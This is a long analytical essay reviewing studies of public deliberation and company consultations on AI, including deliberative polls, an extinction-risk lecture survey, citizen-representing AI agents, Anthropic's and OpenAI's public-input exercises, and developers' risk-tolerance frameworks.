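Even with such a familiar technology, a participant can know more, or change her mind, without judging better. Suppose she learns from a briefing that a landlord's software turns away 1 in 10 reliable tenants, and decides to oppose it. If the briefing left out that human letting agents turn away 2 in 10, she may now oppose something that her own values would have favoured. How well she judges depends on how well her answer fits what she cares about, given the relevant facts, and that fit is much harder to measure than a change of opinion.

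### Support for AI in government decisions

Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and three colleagues ran a deliberative poll on three government uses of AI: relocating refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and deciding on parole. According to Stanford CDDRL, participants became more supportive of these uses after learning more about them. A control group answered the same questions before and after the event, so the event probably raised support.

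Stanford CDDRL presents the result as experimental backing for earlier studies that had found more support for AI among people who knew more about it. The design doesn't quite establish that, because it compared people who attended with people who did not, and attendees also met one another and discussed the cases. Some may have become more supportive because the people in their group were reasonable and the event was pleasant. To isolate the effect of knowledge, the researchers would have had to vary what participants learned while keeping everything else the same.

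### A public lecture on extinction

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They heard a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation and 13 minutes of audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event, which asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

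Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had previously heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
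| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimate were only two people, so the last row is weak evidence. The newcomers' result is stronger, because nine of the 15 changed their answer and all nine raised it, by about 20 points on average. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all nine moving up would be 1 in 512.

The organisers made some effort to present both sides. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and led the conversation, raised objections he had collected from colleagues and from people working on AI safety. He asked, for example, whether models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI could. In a deliberative poll, competing experts would have answered the audience's questions, but here no second expert argued that the danger was small. Kestin and Soares also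 wrote the study, so Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

The study had no control group. Ordinary inconsistency in people's answers is unlikely to explain the result, because it would probably have moved some newcomers' estimates down as well as up. But a control group at a different lecture might have shown how far people raise their estimates because they can tell what the speaker believes. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure and note that anonymous answers only partly reduce it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk had failed to persuade them, the matched sample overstates the effect. The researchers also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when someone impressed by Soares might have rated her earlier knowledge lower than she would have before the talk.

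People's confidence in their estimates also rose, by 0.3 points overall on a five-point scale and most among newcomers, by 0.8 points. Kestin and Soares think this fits with people updating their beliefs and gaining clarity. But a persuasive talk that left out half the evidence could have the same effect, and an hour with one speaker gives people little reason to feel surer about a question on which researchers disagree.

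### Why opinions moved in opposite directions

Arnesen's participants became more favorable to AI, while the Harvard audience grew more worried about it. These results are compatible because the studies covered different uses and risks of AI. Someone can support software that helps to place refugees and still think that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The Harvard audience also gave a probability, which is a factual estimate. The talk raised their estimate of p in the release formula, but nobody measured how much harm they would accept for a benefit.

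The difference could also come from what people heard. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of a deliberative poll on chatbots that Stanford and Meta held in 2023. Participants came away more positive about AI, and according to Stanford CDDRL the change was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with it. So newcomers were particularly movable in both cases, but they became more optimistic after a forum on chatbots and more alarmed after a talk on extinction. Learning alone can't explain these opposite shifts, unless the two groups learned very different things.

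The topic and the briefing changed together in these studies, so we can't tell which mattered more. A new experiment could separate them by keeping the extinction question and randomly assigning half the audience to a speaker who considers the risk remote. If the newcomers who heard that speaker lowered their estimates by 12 points, the direction of change would depend largely on the speaker. If they raised their estimates anyway, the subject itself would seem to alarm people once they thought about it for an hour.

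### Reasons, examples and new information

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined how participants' opinions changed relative to one another, to find out whether discussion makes people reconsider. Suppose one person supports a proposal more strongly than another. If both become more supportive by the same amount, their order stays the same. If the more sceptical person overtakes the other, at least one of them has moved in a way that a general drift of opinion would not explain.

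The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The share that reverse is therefore (1 − τ)/2. For the chatbot forum, they compared 1,529 participants with 1,094 controls on 44 questions. The median τ was 0.385 among controls and 0.327 among participants. On a typical question, about 31 of every 100 pairs of controls reversed their order, compared with about 34 of every 100 pairs of participants (counting ties that the researchers broke at random).

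The effect was consistent, appearing on 41 of the 44 questions, but it was small compared with the inconsistency in the controls' answers. The controls received no material and joined no discussion, yet their answers changed nearly as much as those of the briefed participants. Without controls, researchers could easily mistake this inconsistency for people changing their minds.

Participation helped people form opinions. The share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed among controls. Participation didn't reliably make people agree. Disagreement among participants fell on most questions about chatbots, but it also fell among controls. In an earlier forum on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, participants ended up further apart on 28 of 71 questions, while controls did so on 2.

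To study why opinions move, Goyal and colleagues analyzed a 2021 event in which 617 people from US colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms. One AI model rated 6,232 statements for how well the speaker justified a point and how much new material the speaker added. Another rated whether each statement supported or opposed the proposal. Groups tended to move in the direction their members had argued for. If the average statement went from neutral to fully supportive, average opinion rose by an estimated 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated rise was about 2.1 points if justification was also one point higher on a five-point scale. The amount of new material made no significant difference.

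This seems encouraging, since people should respond to reasons, but the study cannot show that groups followed the sounder argument. The AI model gave high marks for justification to statements that included "examples or anecdotes", and a vivid anecdote may be misleading. A story about a hospital that lost its records to hackers would score well even if such attacks were extremely rare.

The finding about novelty is weak evidence against informing citizens, because it concerns new points raised during the discussion. Participants had already read a briefing and may have learned the important facts there. The estimate for novelty is also imprecise, and its margin of error reaches almost as high as the estimated effect of justification. Goyal and colleagues warn that their measure of novelty may need revisiting.

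They also warn that they cannot establish causes because the event had no control group. If the briefing had already persuaded most of a group, its members would both speak in favour of a proposal and report greater support for it afterwards. People who said nothing about a proposal also shifted in the direction of the discussion they heard, which makes it less likely that speakers were only voicing views that had already changed. The briefing could still explain the shift, since the silent members had read it too.

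### Conversations with AI models

If the group matters less than the arguments, people might reach similar views by discussing a question with a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots, and the others included voting, energy and taxes. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic before and after talking to one of six AI models. A random quarter talked to the model about travel instead of their topic.

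The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes, and roughly 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after these conversations. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. So the content of the conversation seems to have mattered, and using a chatbot does not by itself explain the result, even for proposals about chatbots.

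The result suggests that some of the opinion change in a deliberative poll comes from facts and arguments that people could also encounter on their own. Talking with other people seems to have a different effect, since the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale in the original polls but did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that users may hear what they want to hear more often from a model than from a political opponent, but did not test this explanation.

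They also conclude that the models have "broadly epistemically desirable effects", meaning roughly that the models improve how people form their views. This follows only if deliberative polls have such effects, because the experiment uses those polls as its standard. If the AI models and the experts who wrote the briefings had relied on the same mistaken sources, both would have pushed people in the same wrong direction, and the models would still have scored well.

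Hewitt and colleagues concede that no briefing is entirely free of bias and that a model might sometimes influence people better than a poll did. They also expect polls on fast-changing subjects such as AI to go out of date. Participants in the 2023 forum on chatbots could not have known about the cyber capabilities that OpenAI found in Astra three years later. Using their opinions to judge decisions about Astra would assume that this information would not have changed those opinions.

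### AI agents that stand in for citizens

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, went further and let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. They asked 746 Americans how to divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the options included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each participant went through three procedures in random order, with a randomly chosen topic each time:

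- **Direct discussion.** The participant discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other citizens.
- **Representation.** An AI agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion for her.
- **Single AI.** One AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion.

Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that, on a longer questionnaire, representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. On the simple ratings out of 10, it closed only a little more than half. Participants rated representation about as highly as direct discussion on fairness. Even direct discussion included only one human, so the study can't show how representation compares with a citizens' assembly.

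In a separate experiment with almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents pulled the final budget further towards their person's wishes if their instructions told them to write at length, cooperate less or demand specific figures. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one company's model rather than another's. Citizens would therefore have unequal influence, and those who knew how to instruct their agents would have more than those who did not. Designers could limit message length and vary the speaking order, but Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested such remedies.

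Participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without going through a procedure, so part of both changes is probably the inconsistency that Goyal and colleagues found among their controls. The difference between the two figures is small but makes sense, since people absent from a discussion have less reason to reconsider.

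Anthis and colleagues hope agents could help where subjects are highly technical, or where companies and governments cannot share information with the public. The agents' authority is also weakest in these cases. Suppose a citizen tells her agent to support releasing a model if it cannot break into hospitals. In a confidential discussion, the agent learns that the model cannot break into hospitals but can break into water companies. Her instruction doesn't cover water companies, so the agent has to guess what she would want, and she can't correct the guess because she isn't allowed to know about the danger. If the company then said that she had accepted the risk, it would be treating a prediction about her as her consent. Yudkowsky warned against the same step when he imagined a politician who claims to know Fred's true wishes.

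An agent standing in for a citizen can reasonably present her reasons, apply an instruction she has given, and report back when something unexpected comes up. But it can't accept a risk she has never heard of, renew a mandate she has not reviewed, or consent for a bystander who has no agent in the discussion. Her satisfaction with the agent doesn't give it that authority, just as being happy with a lawyer doesn't authorise him to sell his client's house. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend that agents amplify what people contribute rather than replace them.

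### What the studies measured

Most of these studies measured whether people changed their minds. Arnesen and colleagues also report that participants learned about the uses of AI they discussed. Kestin and Soares recorded estimates and confidence but did not test what people had learned from the talk. Goyal and colleagues analysed opinions, and their ratings of justification apply to the discussion rather than to the quality of the conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues compared one set of opinion changes with another. Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction, fairness and changes in people's budgets.

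*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment from spring 2026 in which about 400 students discuss AI in higher education. The researchers randomly vary whether students use AI to learn about the subject and whether AI helps to combine their views. Because they measure knowledge and attitudes separately, they could find that AI helps students learn without changing their attitudes, or the reverse.

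None of the studies shows that participants' judgments came to fit their own values better, and none tested value judgments about capabilities that did not yet exist. The Harvard survey came closest because it asked about extinction, which would require AI far beyond today's. But its main question asked for a forecast, and nobody can yet check the answers. It also asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 93% already agreed before the talk. That statement named no trade-offs, so participants could agree without accepting any sacrifice.

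### An experiment with different forecasts

An experiment could study judgments about releasing a model that a company expects to build within about a year. Before any briefing, each participant would choose between fully described outcomes, for example by saying how many hospital closures would outweigh a new treatment for a common disease. From these choices, the researchers could calculate the highest probability of harm at which that participant should support release.

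They would then randomly give participants one of four briefings. These would differ only in what they contained about the chance of a serious attack:

1. Experts put it at 3%.
2. Experts put it at 12%.
3. Experts disagree, with estimates from 3% to 12%.
4. Nobody can give a useful figure.

To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers would need real experts who held each view, and they would show everyone all four briefings at the end. Half the participants in each group would read and discuss their briefing, and half would only read it. All would then take a short test on its contents, decide for or against release, and list any conditions they wanted to attach.

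Suppose half the participants have limits above 3% and a fifth have limits above 12%. If people follow their own values, about 50% should support release after the first briefing and 20% after the second. The researchers would also have to compare each person's decision with her own limit, because the totals could be right even if the cautious people were the ones supporting release. If discussion helps people judge, decisions should match limits more often among those who discussed the briefing than among those who only read it.

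The researchers would measure people's limits again after the briefing. A higher forecast gives people a reason to oppose release, but no reason to think a closed hospital is worse than they did before. If people who read the 12% forecast lowered their limits, the briefing would have changed their values as well as their beliefs. Each group could then read another group's briefing and answer again. If people who had read the same material still disagreed depending on which forecast they saw first, whoever chose the order would have too much influence.

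The fourth briefing matters most for shared uncertainty, where the formula gives no answer to compare with people's decisions. The researchers could instead randomly assign participants to be told either that the company can withdraw the model within a day or that nobody can withdraw it. People who understand the situation should usually be more cautious about the permanent release, even without a figure. If the two groups gave the same answers, participants would probably not be ready to set a mandate under uncertainty, however much they had learned about the technology.

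With 400 people in each of two groups, chance alone could produce a gap in support of about 7 points. Small-group discussion would widen that margin a little because members influence one another. The experiment would therefore need several times as many participants as the October 2025 poll, which would raise its cost.

A year later, once the model existed, the researchers could bring participants back to see whether they still stood by their decisions. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues waited about as long in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveying a control group immediately after a national deliberative poll and again about a year later. In the AI experiment, the researchers would compare the original participants with a new group briefed on what had happened. If the original participants had opposed a release that the new group supported, the conditions they had set would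 help to explain why. Someone who had written "not until independent testers can examine it" might have made a sensible decision on the information she had.

The experiment assumes that a participant's values before the briefing are the right standard for judging her decision afterwards, but discussion may change those values for good reasons. She might lower her limit after hearing from a nurse who had worked through an attack on a hospital, and the researchers would count that as a mismatch. They could ask her why she changed it and, a year later, whether she was glad she had.

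## Public input that companies and governments have collected on AI

Researchers ran most of the experiments above to learn how people form opinions. Companies that consult the public usually want guidance on how their models should behave, and some have used the answers in training. These companies have mostly asked how a chatbot or an agent should treat its user, and rarely how much risk of catastrophe to accept or how fast to develop AI.

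### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

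According to the instructions, the chatbot could write essays and computer code and even help with scientific research, and it might have a significant effect because many people would use it. Participants could also open a list of frequently asked questions. They did not hear from experts, see examples of how a model behaves or talk to one another.

The organisers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced poor answers even when the organisers tried to educate people first. At about that time, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and presumably fewer had discussed it. The constitution therefore came from the part of the public most interested in AI, although its rules would also affect everyone else.

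The participants' statements became training principles in five steps:

1. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275 of the 1,127 submitted.
2. Software divided participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then estimated how likely members of each group were to agree with a statement and multiplied the two figures to give the statement a score.
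3. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged overlapping statements and turned each into an instruction for comparing responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. During training, an AI model used these instructions to compare pairs of responses, and the chatbot learned to produce the kind it preferred.

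The AI rules drawn from public input had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplication in the second step partly answers that objection. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 86% of each group agreed with it, it scored 0.74 and passed. If everyone in the larger group agreed but only 60% of the smaller one did, about 86% of all participants still agreed, but the statement scored 0.60 and was left out. This prevented the larger group from imposing a rule that a large part of the smaller group rejected, but it did not protect a minority scattered across both groups.

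But a method that rewards broad agreement also discards disputed trade-offs. Anthropic lists two statements that it left out, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Christiano wants citizens to settle this kind of conflict. Few people would dispute most of the statements that were kept, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted. Participants probably needed so little information because nobody asked them to give anything up.

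#### How the public model compared

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the constitutions overlapped, but the public's placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models scored almost the same in language (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Human raters slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

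Some differences in the models' behaviour matched differences between the documents. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, apparently because it declined to give opinions more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people who ask an AI to be impartial are not asking it to share their politics.

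None of these tests shows whether the model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) still described the question as uninvestigated. It also reports earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles gave better control over the details. Citizens might therefore have some influence through general values alone, but they could not tell how much. For example, few ordinary conversations would reveal whether the public principle of preferring the response less likely to threaten humanity had worked.

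The moderators also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, for the sound technical reason that the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with access to someone's email could report it today, so the participant had, perhaps without realising it, expressed a view about a future capability. Under a revisable mandate, the organisers could have kept the proposal and put it to a new panel once a model could carry it out.

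### Forums on AI agents

Meta gave participants more help. After its 2023 forum on chatbots, it held another with Stanford in October 2024, on AI agents. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 more in a control group, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL. Participants read background material and a list of pros and cons, discussed 19 proposals in small groups and questioned experts.

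Participants wanted AI agents to report what they were doing, and preferred to choose for themselves whether an agent remembered their past behaviour. They were more willing to let an agent help with a real-life relationship if the other person knew about it. Afterwards, they understood some facts about AI better but still found technical matters such as why models produce false information difficult.

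Participants also used AI more. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. People may have found out what AI was good for, so the rise doesn't show that the briefing was slanted. But Meta benefits when more people use AI, so outsiders have a reason to examine a briefing that it helped organise.

Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft jointly sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that academics and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The 503 participants in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or gave them control, for example by asking for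 approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

The approval rule is evidence that people can make value judgments before they know the consequences. Participants could decide that they wanted the final say no matter how often an agent would send money to the wrong account, so they did not have to predict the error rate. The rule would also remain useful if agents improved, because a user could approve more ambitious actions as she came to trust the agents.

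Having users approve an AI agent's actions works only if the person approving understands the action and bears most of the risk. A customer can check a payment of £80 to a plumber. If an agent proposed 300 changes to a hospital's software in an afternoon, she would have more trouble checking them and would probably start approving them unread. A criminal using a model like Astra would approve every step of an attack. Users' control over their own agents is therefore weak evidence of how much risk bystanders should have to accept.

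The forum's organisers plan to hold another in 2026 with more companies. Their account of the first forum does not mention any product that changed as a result. The six companies it lists do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to design consultation methods, through a grant programme called "Democratic inputs to AI". One team built a "moral graph" from interviews with 500 Americans. Each point in the graph is a value that someone would want ChatGPT to follow in a certain situation, and an arrow between two values means that people judged one wiser than the other in that situation. Unlike Anthropic's list of principles, the arrows show which value should come first, but they don't show how much of one value to give up for the other. They also concern familiar kinds of conversation, such as requests for personal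 advice.

OpenAI later consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. It published results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

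OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts it had selected, covering situations in which reasonable people might want different things. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings, without having read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and the model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

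The 80% is less reassuring than it looks because the AI model might have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like. OpenAI says the model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec. A human reading the same document could have ranked the responses differently.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company did not ask participants whether the amendments expressed what they had meant. It said public input was less likely to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which take precedence over those below them.

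Brennan's objection came up during this review, when the reviewers considered effects that participants could not see in individual exchanges, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Someone who sees a chatbot write one persuasive political message may reasonably judge it helpful, but OpenAI has to consider what happens if a campaign requests ten million, each tailored to its reader. OpenAI also admits that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional dependence.

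OpenAI may have been right to hold back some changes on these grounds. But its own design created much of the participants' ignorance by showing them isolated responses and telling them nothing about scale. Since the problem was largely missing information, OpenAI could have told participants about the ten million messages and asked them to rank the responses again. If they had still wanted the permissive rule, OpenAI could have rejected it only by disagreeing with their values or their estimate of the danger.

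### Public input in the current constitutions

OpenAI announced that it would put some of the changes from the 2025 exercise into the next version of its rules, the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says that the document evolves partly through public feedback and that the company is investing in further exercises of this kind.

Anthropic used the 2023 public constitution mainly for a research model, but *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that one clause also went into the training of a released model. Anthropic added the clause, which encouraged respect for the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

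In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Willison counted fifteen outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. Ideas from the 2023 exercise may have survived in the new text. The outside reviewers could have improved it considerably, but they were advisers invited by the company, not a sample of the public.

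### Few questions about catastrophe or pace

The exercises differ in method but ask about much the same things:

| Exercise | Present or near-term behaviour | Catastrophic risk, pace or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Honesty, bias, accessibility, helpfulness | 3 of 21 example statements; several submitted by participants |
| Meta, 2024 | Memory, consent, emotional cues, relationships | None in the published summary |
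| OpenAI, 2025 | Politics, sexual content, pseudoscience, fairness | None in the published account |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Privacy, approval, medical and financial tasks | None in the published summary |

Anthropic's exercise is the partial exception. Its organisers wrote 21 example statements and labelled three of them as relevant to existential risk. Only one of the three mentioned a threat to humanity; the other two were about avoiding harm to anyone and obeying the user. Participants went further, proposing that AI should never control humans, and that it should not have the ambition to rule them or wish to eradicate them. The example about threatening humanity may have prompted some of these proposals, but participants evidently thought the subject was acceptable in a survey about a chatbot.

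Those proposals became principles such as "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Like the statement that 93% of the Harvard audience already accepted, this principle requires its supporters to give up nothing. It gives no guidance on whether to delay a useful model that has a 1% chance of escaping control, or on how long a delay would be worthwhile. It also applies to a choice between two responses, which comes after the company has decided to build the model.

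Governments can ask broader questions than companies can, because they have powers over companies as well as models. Taiwan may have gone furthest, with the assemblies on AI risk that Audrey Tang describes. If any of those assemblies covered loss of control, they discussed a subject that none of the companies put to a panel. Tang represents the government, however, so an independent account of what the assemblies changed would be better evidence. The European citizens' panel dealt with protecting democracy, and Stanford's October 2025 poll dealt with automated decisions about people. Neither subject requires citizens to judge systems that don't exist yet.

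#### Consulting the public about risk tolerance

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will identify and respond to catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these documents against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

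One criterion was whether the developer consulted the public, or sought guidance from regulators, when it set its risk tolerance. Eleven developers scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for saying that it drew on relevant research and on information shared through industry forums. Neither is a public consultation, so there was essentially no evidence that any of the twelve had consulted the public.

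The scores are based on companies' written frameworks, so a developer that consulted people without mentioning it there would also get 0%. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere have all taken part in exercises described above, so they know how to organise a consultation, or whom to ask, and have done so on other questions.

Stelling and colleagues also found that no developer states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such a harm would be acceptable. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also with no probability. Two people could both endorse OpenAI's definition even if one would accept a 1 in 100 chance per year of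 such harm and the other only 1 in 10,000.

On this evidence, experts at AI companies have not chosen a risk tolerance that anybody could check, although critics of public participation often assume that experts would choose one if citizens did not. The experts may have good reasons, since the probability of an unprecedented disaster is very hard to estimate. But they could have set a limit before estimating that probability, as the two citizens in the release example did.

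### How much authority companies have handed over

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for measuring how much power an organisation transfers to a democratic process. It calls the steps Democracy Levels:

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it wishes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
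| L3 | Makes binding decisions |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a stated condition is met |
| L5 | Also decides when and how public processes take place |

The paper places Meta's forums at L1 and says that Anthropic's exercise arguably reached the same level. Some of its authors work at Meta, though L1 is not a favorable rating. By the same definitions, OpenAI's 2025 exercise and the Industry-Wide Forum are also L1. The companies or their partners chose the topics and when to ask about them, and each company could ignore the answers.

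Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same participants and voting software, but it would have had to decide beforehand how it would edit statements and on what grounds it could reject them. A promise to adopt the result would have raised the process to L3. Meta has already accepted binding decisions from its Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts. That power is at L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public.

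*Democratic AI is Possible* warns against giving binding power to a process that leaves participants uninformed or open to manipulation, since the organisation might then be stuck with a bad decision. Anthropic's participants had no real briefing, so there was a case for giving them only an advisory role.

A binding decision also gives the public little authority if it is vague. Under the public constitution, the model should be as helpful to the user as possible and avoid encouraging harm to others. Suppose Anthropic had promised to follow both principles, and a hospital technician asked for code that demonstrated a security flaw. The code could help protect the hospital, but an attacker could reuse it. Helping would fit the first principle and refusing would fit the second, so Anthropic or its model would still make the choice. To make it themselves, citizens would have needed to know enough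 of the facts to state a trade-off between the principles.

#### The case for starting small

The companies and organisers have a reasonable defence. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that AI developers are closer to the information that decisions require and can act before governments regulate. They can test methods that governments adopt later, and an institution that attempts too much at once may discredit the idea. It also replies to the worry that democratic processes would slow AI down, saying that they need not be slow if people invest in better ones. (Whether slowing down would be bad is, of course, one of the questions a public might want to answer.)

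Even advisory exercises can produce written principles and data that outsiders can use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the judgments of anonymous workers who rate a model's responses. Anthropic and OpenAI also released the data they collected, so critics can compare what people said with what the companies did, which they could not do with a private focus group.

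Control of the agenda is harder to defend. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the moral case for democratic decisions is strongest when a choice burdens third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large. Its example is the safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet before release. A chatbot's tone or memory settings meet these conditions only weakly, because a dissatisfied user can often change the settings or use another product. By this standard, companies have consulted the public mainly on the questions where its claim to decide is weakest.

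Huang and colleagues warned that their own method might distract from public input into a company's governance, or that people might wrongly treat it as suitable for that purpose.

A risk tolerance can be set long before anyone trains the model it will apply to. The public could therefore help set one even though, as companies could point out, decisions to release a particular model involve secret information and have to be made within weeks. A panel could spend three months deciding what yearly chance of a thousand deaths to accept, and in return for what benefits, without seeing any confidential test. Evaluators would later compare each model with the limit. The panel could also write the second rule needed for cases where evaluators cannot produce a credible estimate.

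A company could give such a limit some legal force by including it in its safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine would be small for a company with billions in revenue, and the company could still rewrite its framework. But if the limit were a number, people without technical knowledge could see when the company had weakened it. For example, if a panel had accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the next version of the framework allowed 1 in 1,000, they could see that the company had allowed itself ten times the risk.

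## Surveys of the public and of experts

Pollsters have asked the public about the subjects that AI companies mostly left out of their consultations, including catastrophic risk and the pace of development. Large majorities say they want strict safety rules. But respondents usually answer within minutes and with little briefing, so an 80% majority may reflect settled values or only the wording of the question.

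### How stable first answers are

The most direct way to test whether people's answers are stable is to ask them the same question twice. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse compared Americans' answers across several interviews and concluded that many had no real opinion on major issues and answered almost at random. Answers about AI are also unstable. In the unbriefed control group for Meta's chatbot forum, about 31 of every 100 pairs of people changed order when a typical question was repeated. Perfectly stable answers would give 0 and random ones 50, so these answers were closer to random. The figure is high partly because the measure counts small shifts. Someone who moves from 7 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 can change places with many other people and still support the proposal.

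Public opinion as a whole may be steadier than individual opinions, since individual changes can cancel out. When the Australian polling company Roy Morgan asked whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, 20% said yes in 2023 and 25% did in October 2025. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports two national surveys, held six months apart, in which jobs, privacy and criminal misuse were the top concerns both times. Steady totals help a government judge what the public will tolerate, but they don't show that anybody has weighed the downsides.

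Researchers can also put opposed statements to the same people. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. Only 26% disagreed with the first statement, so at least 9% of respondents agreed with the second without disagreeing with the first. Some of them may have had a sensible view, such as that AI will improve medicine and ruin the job market.

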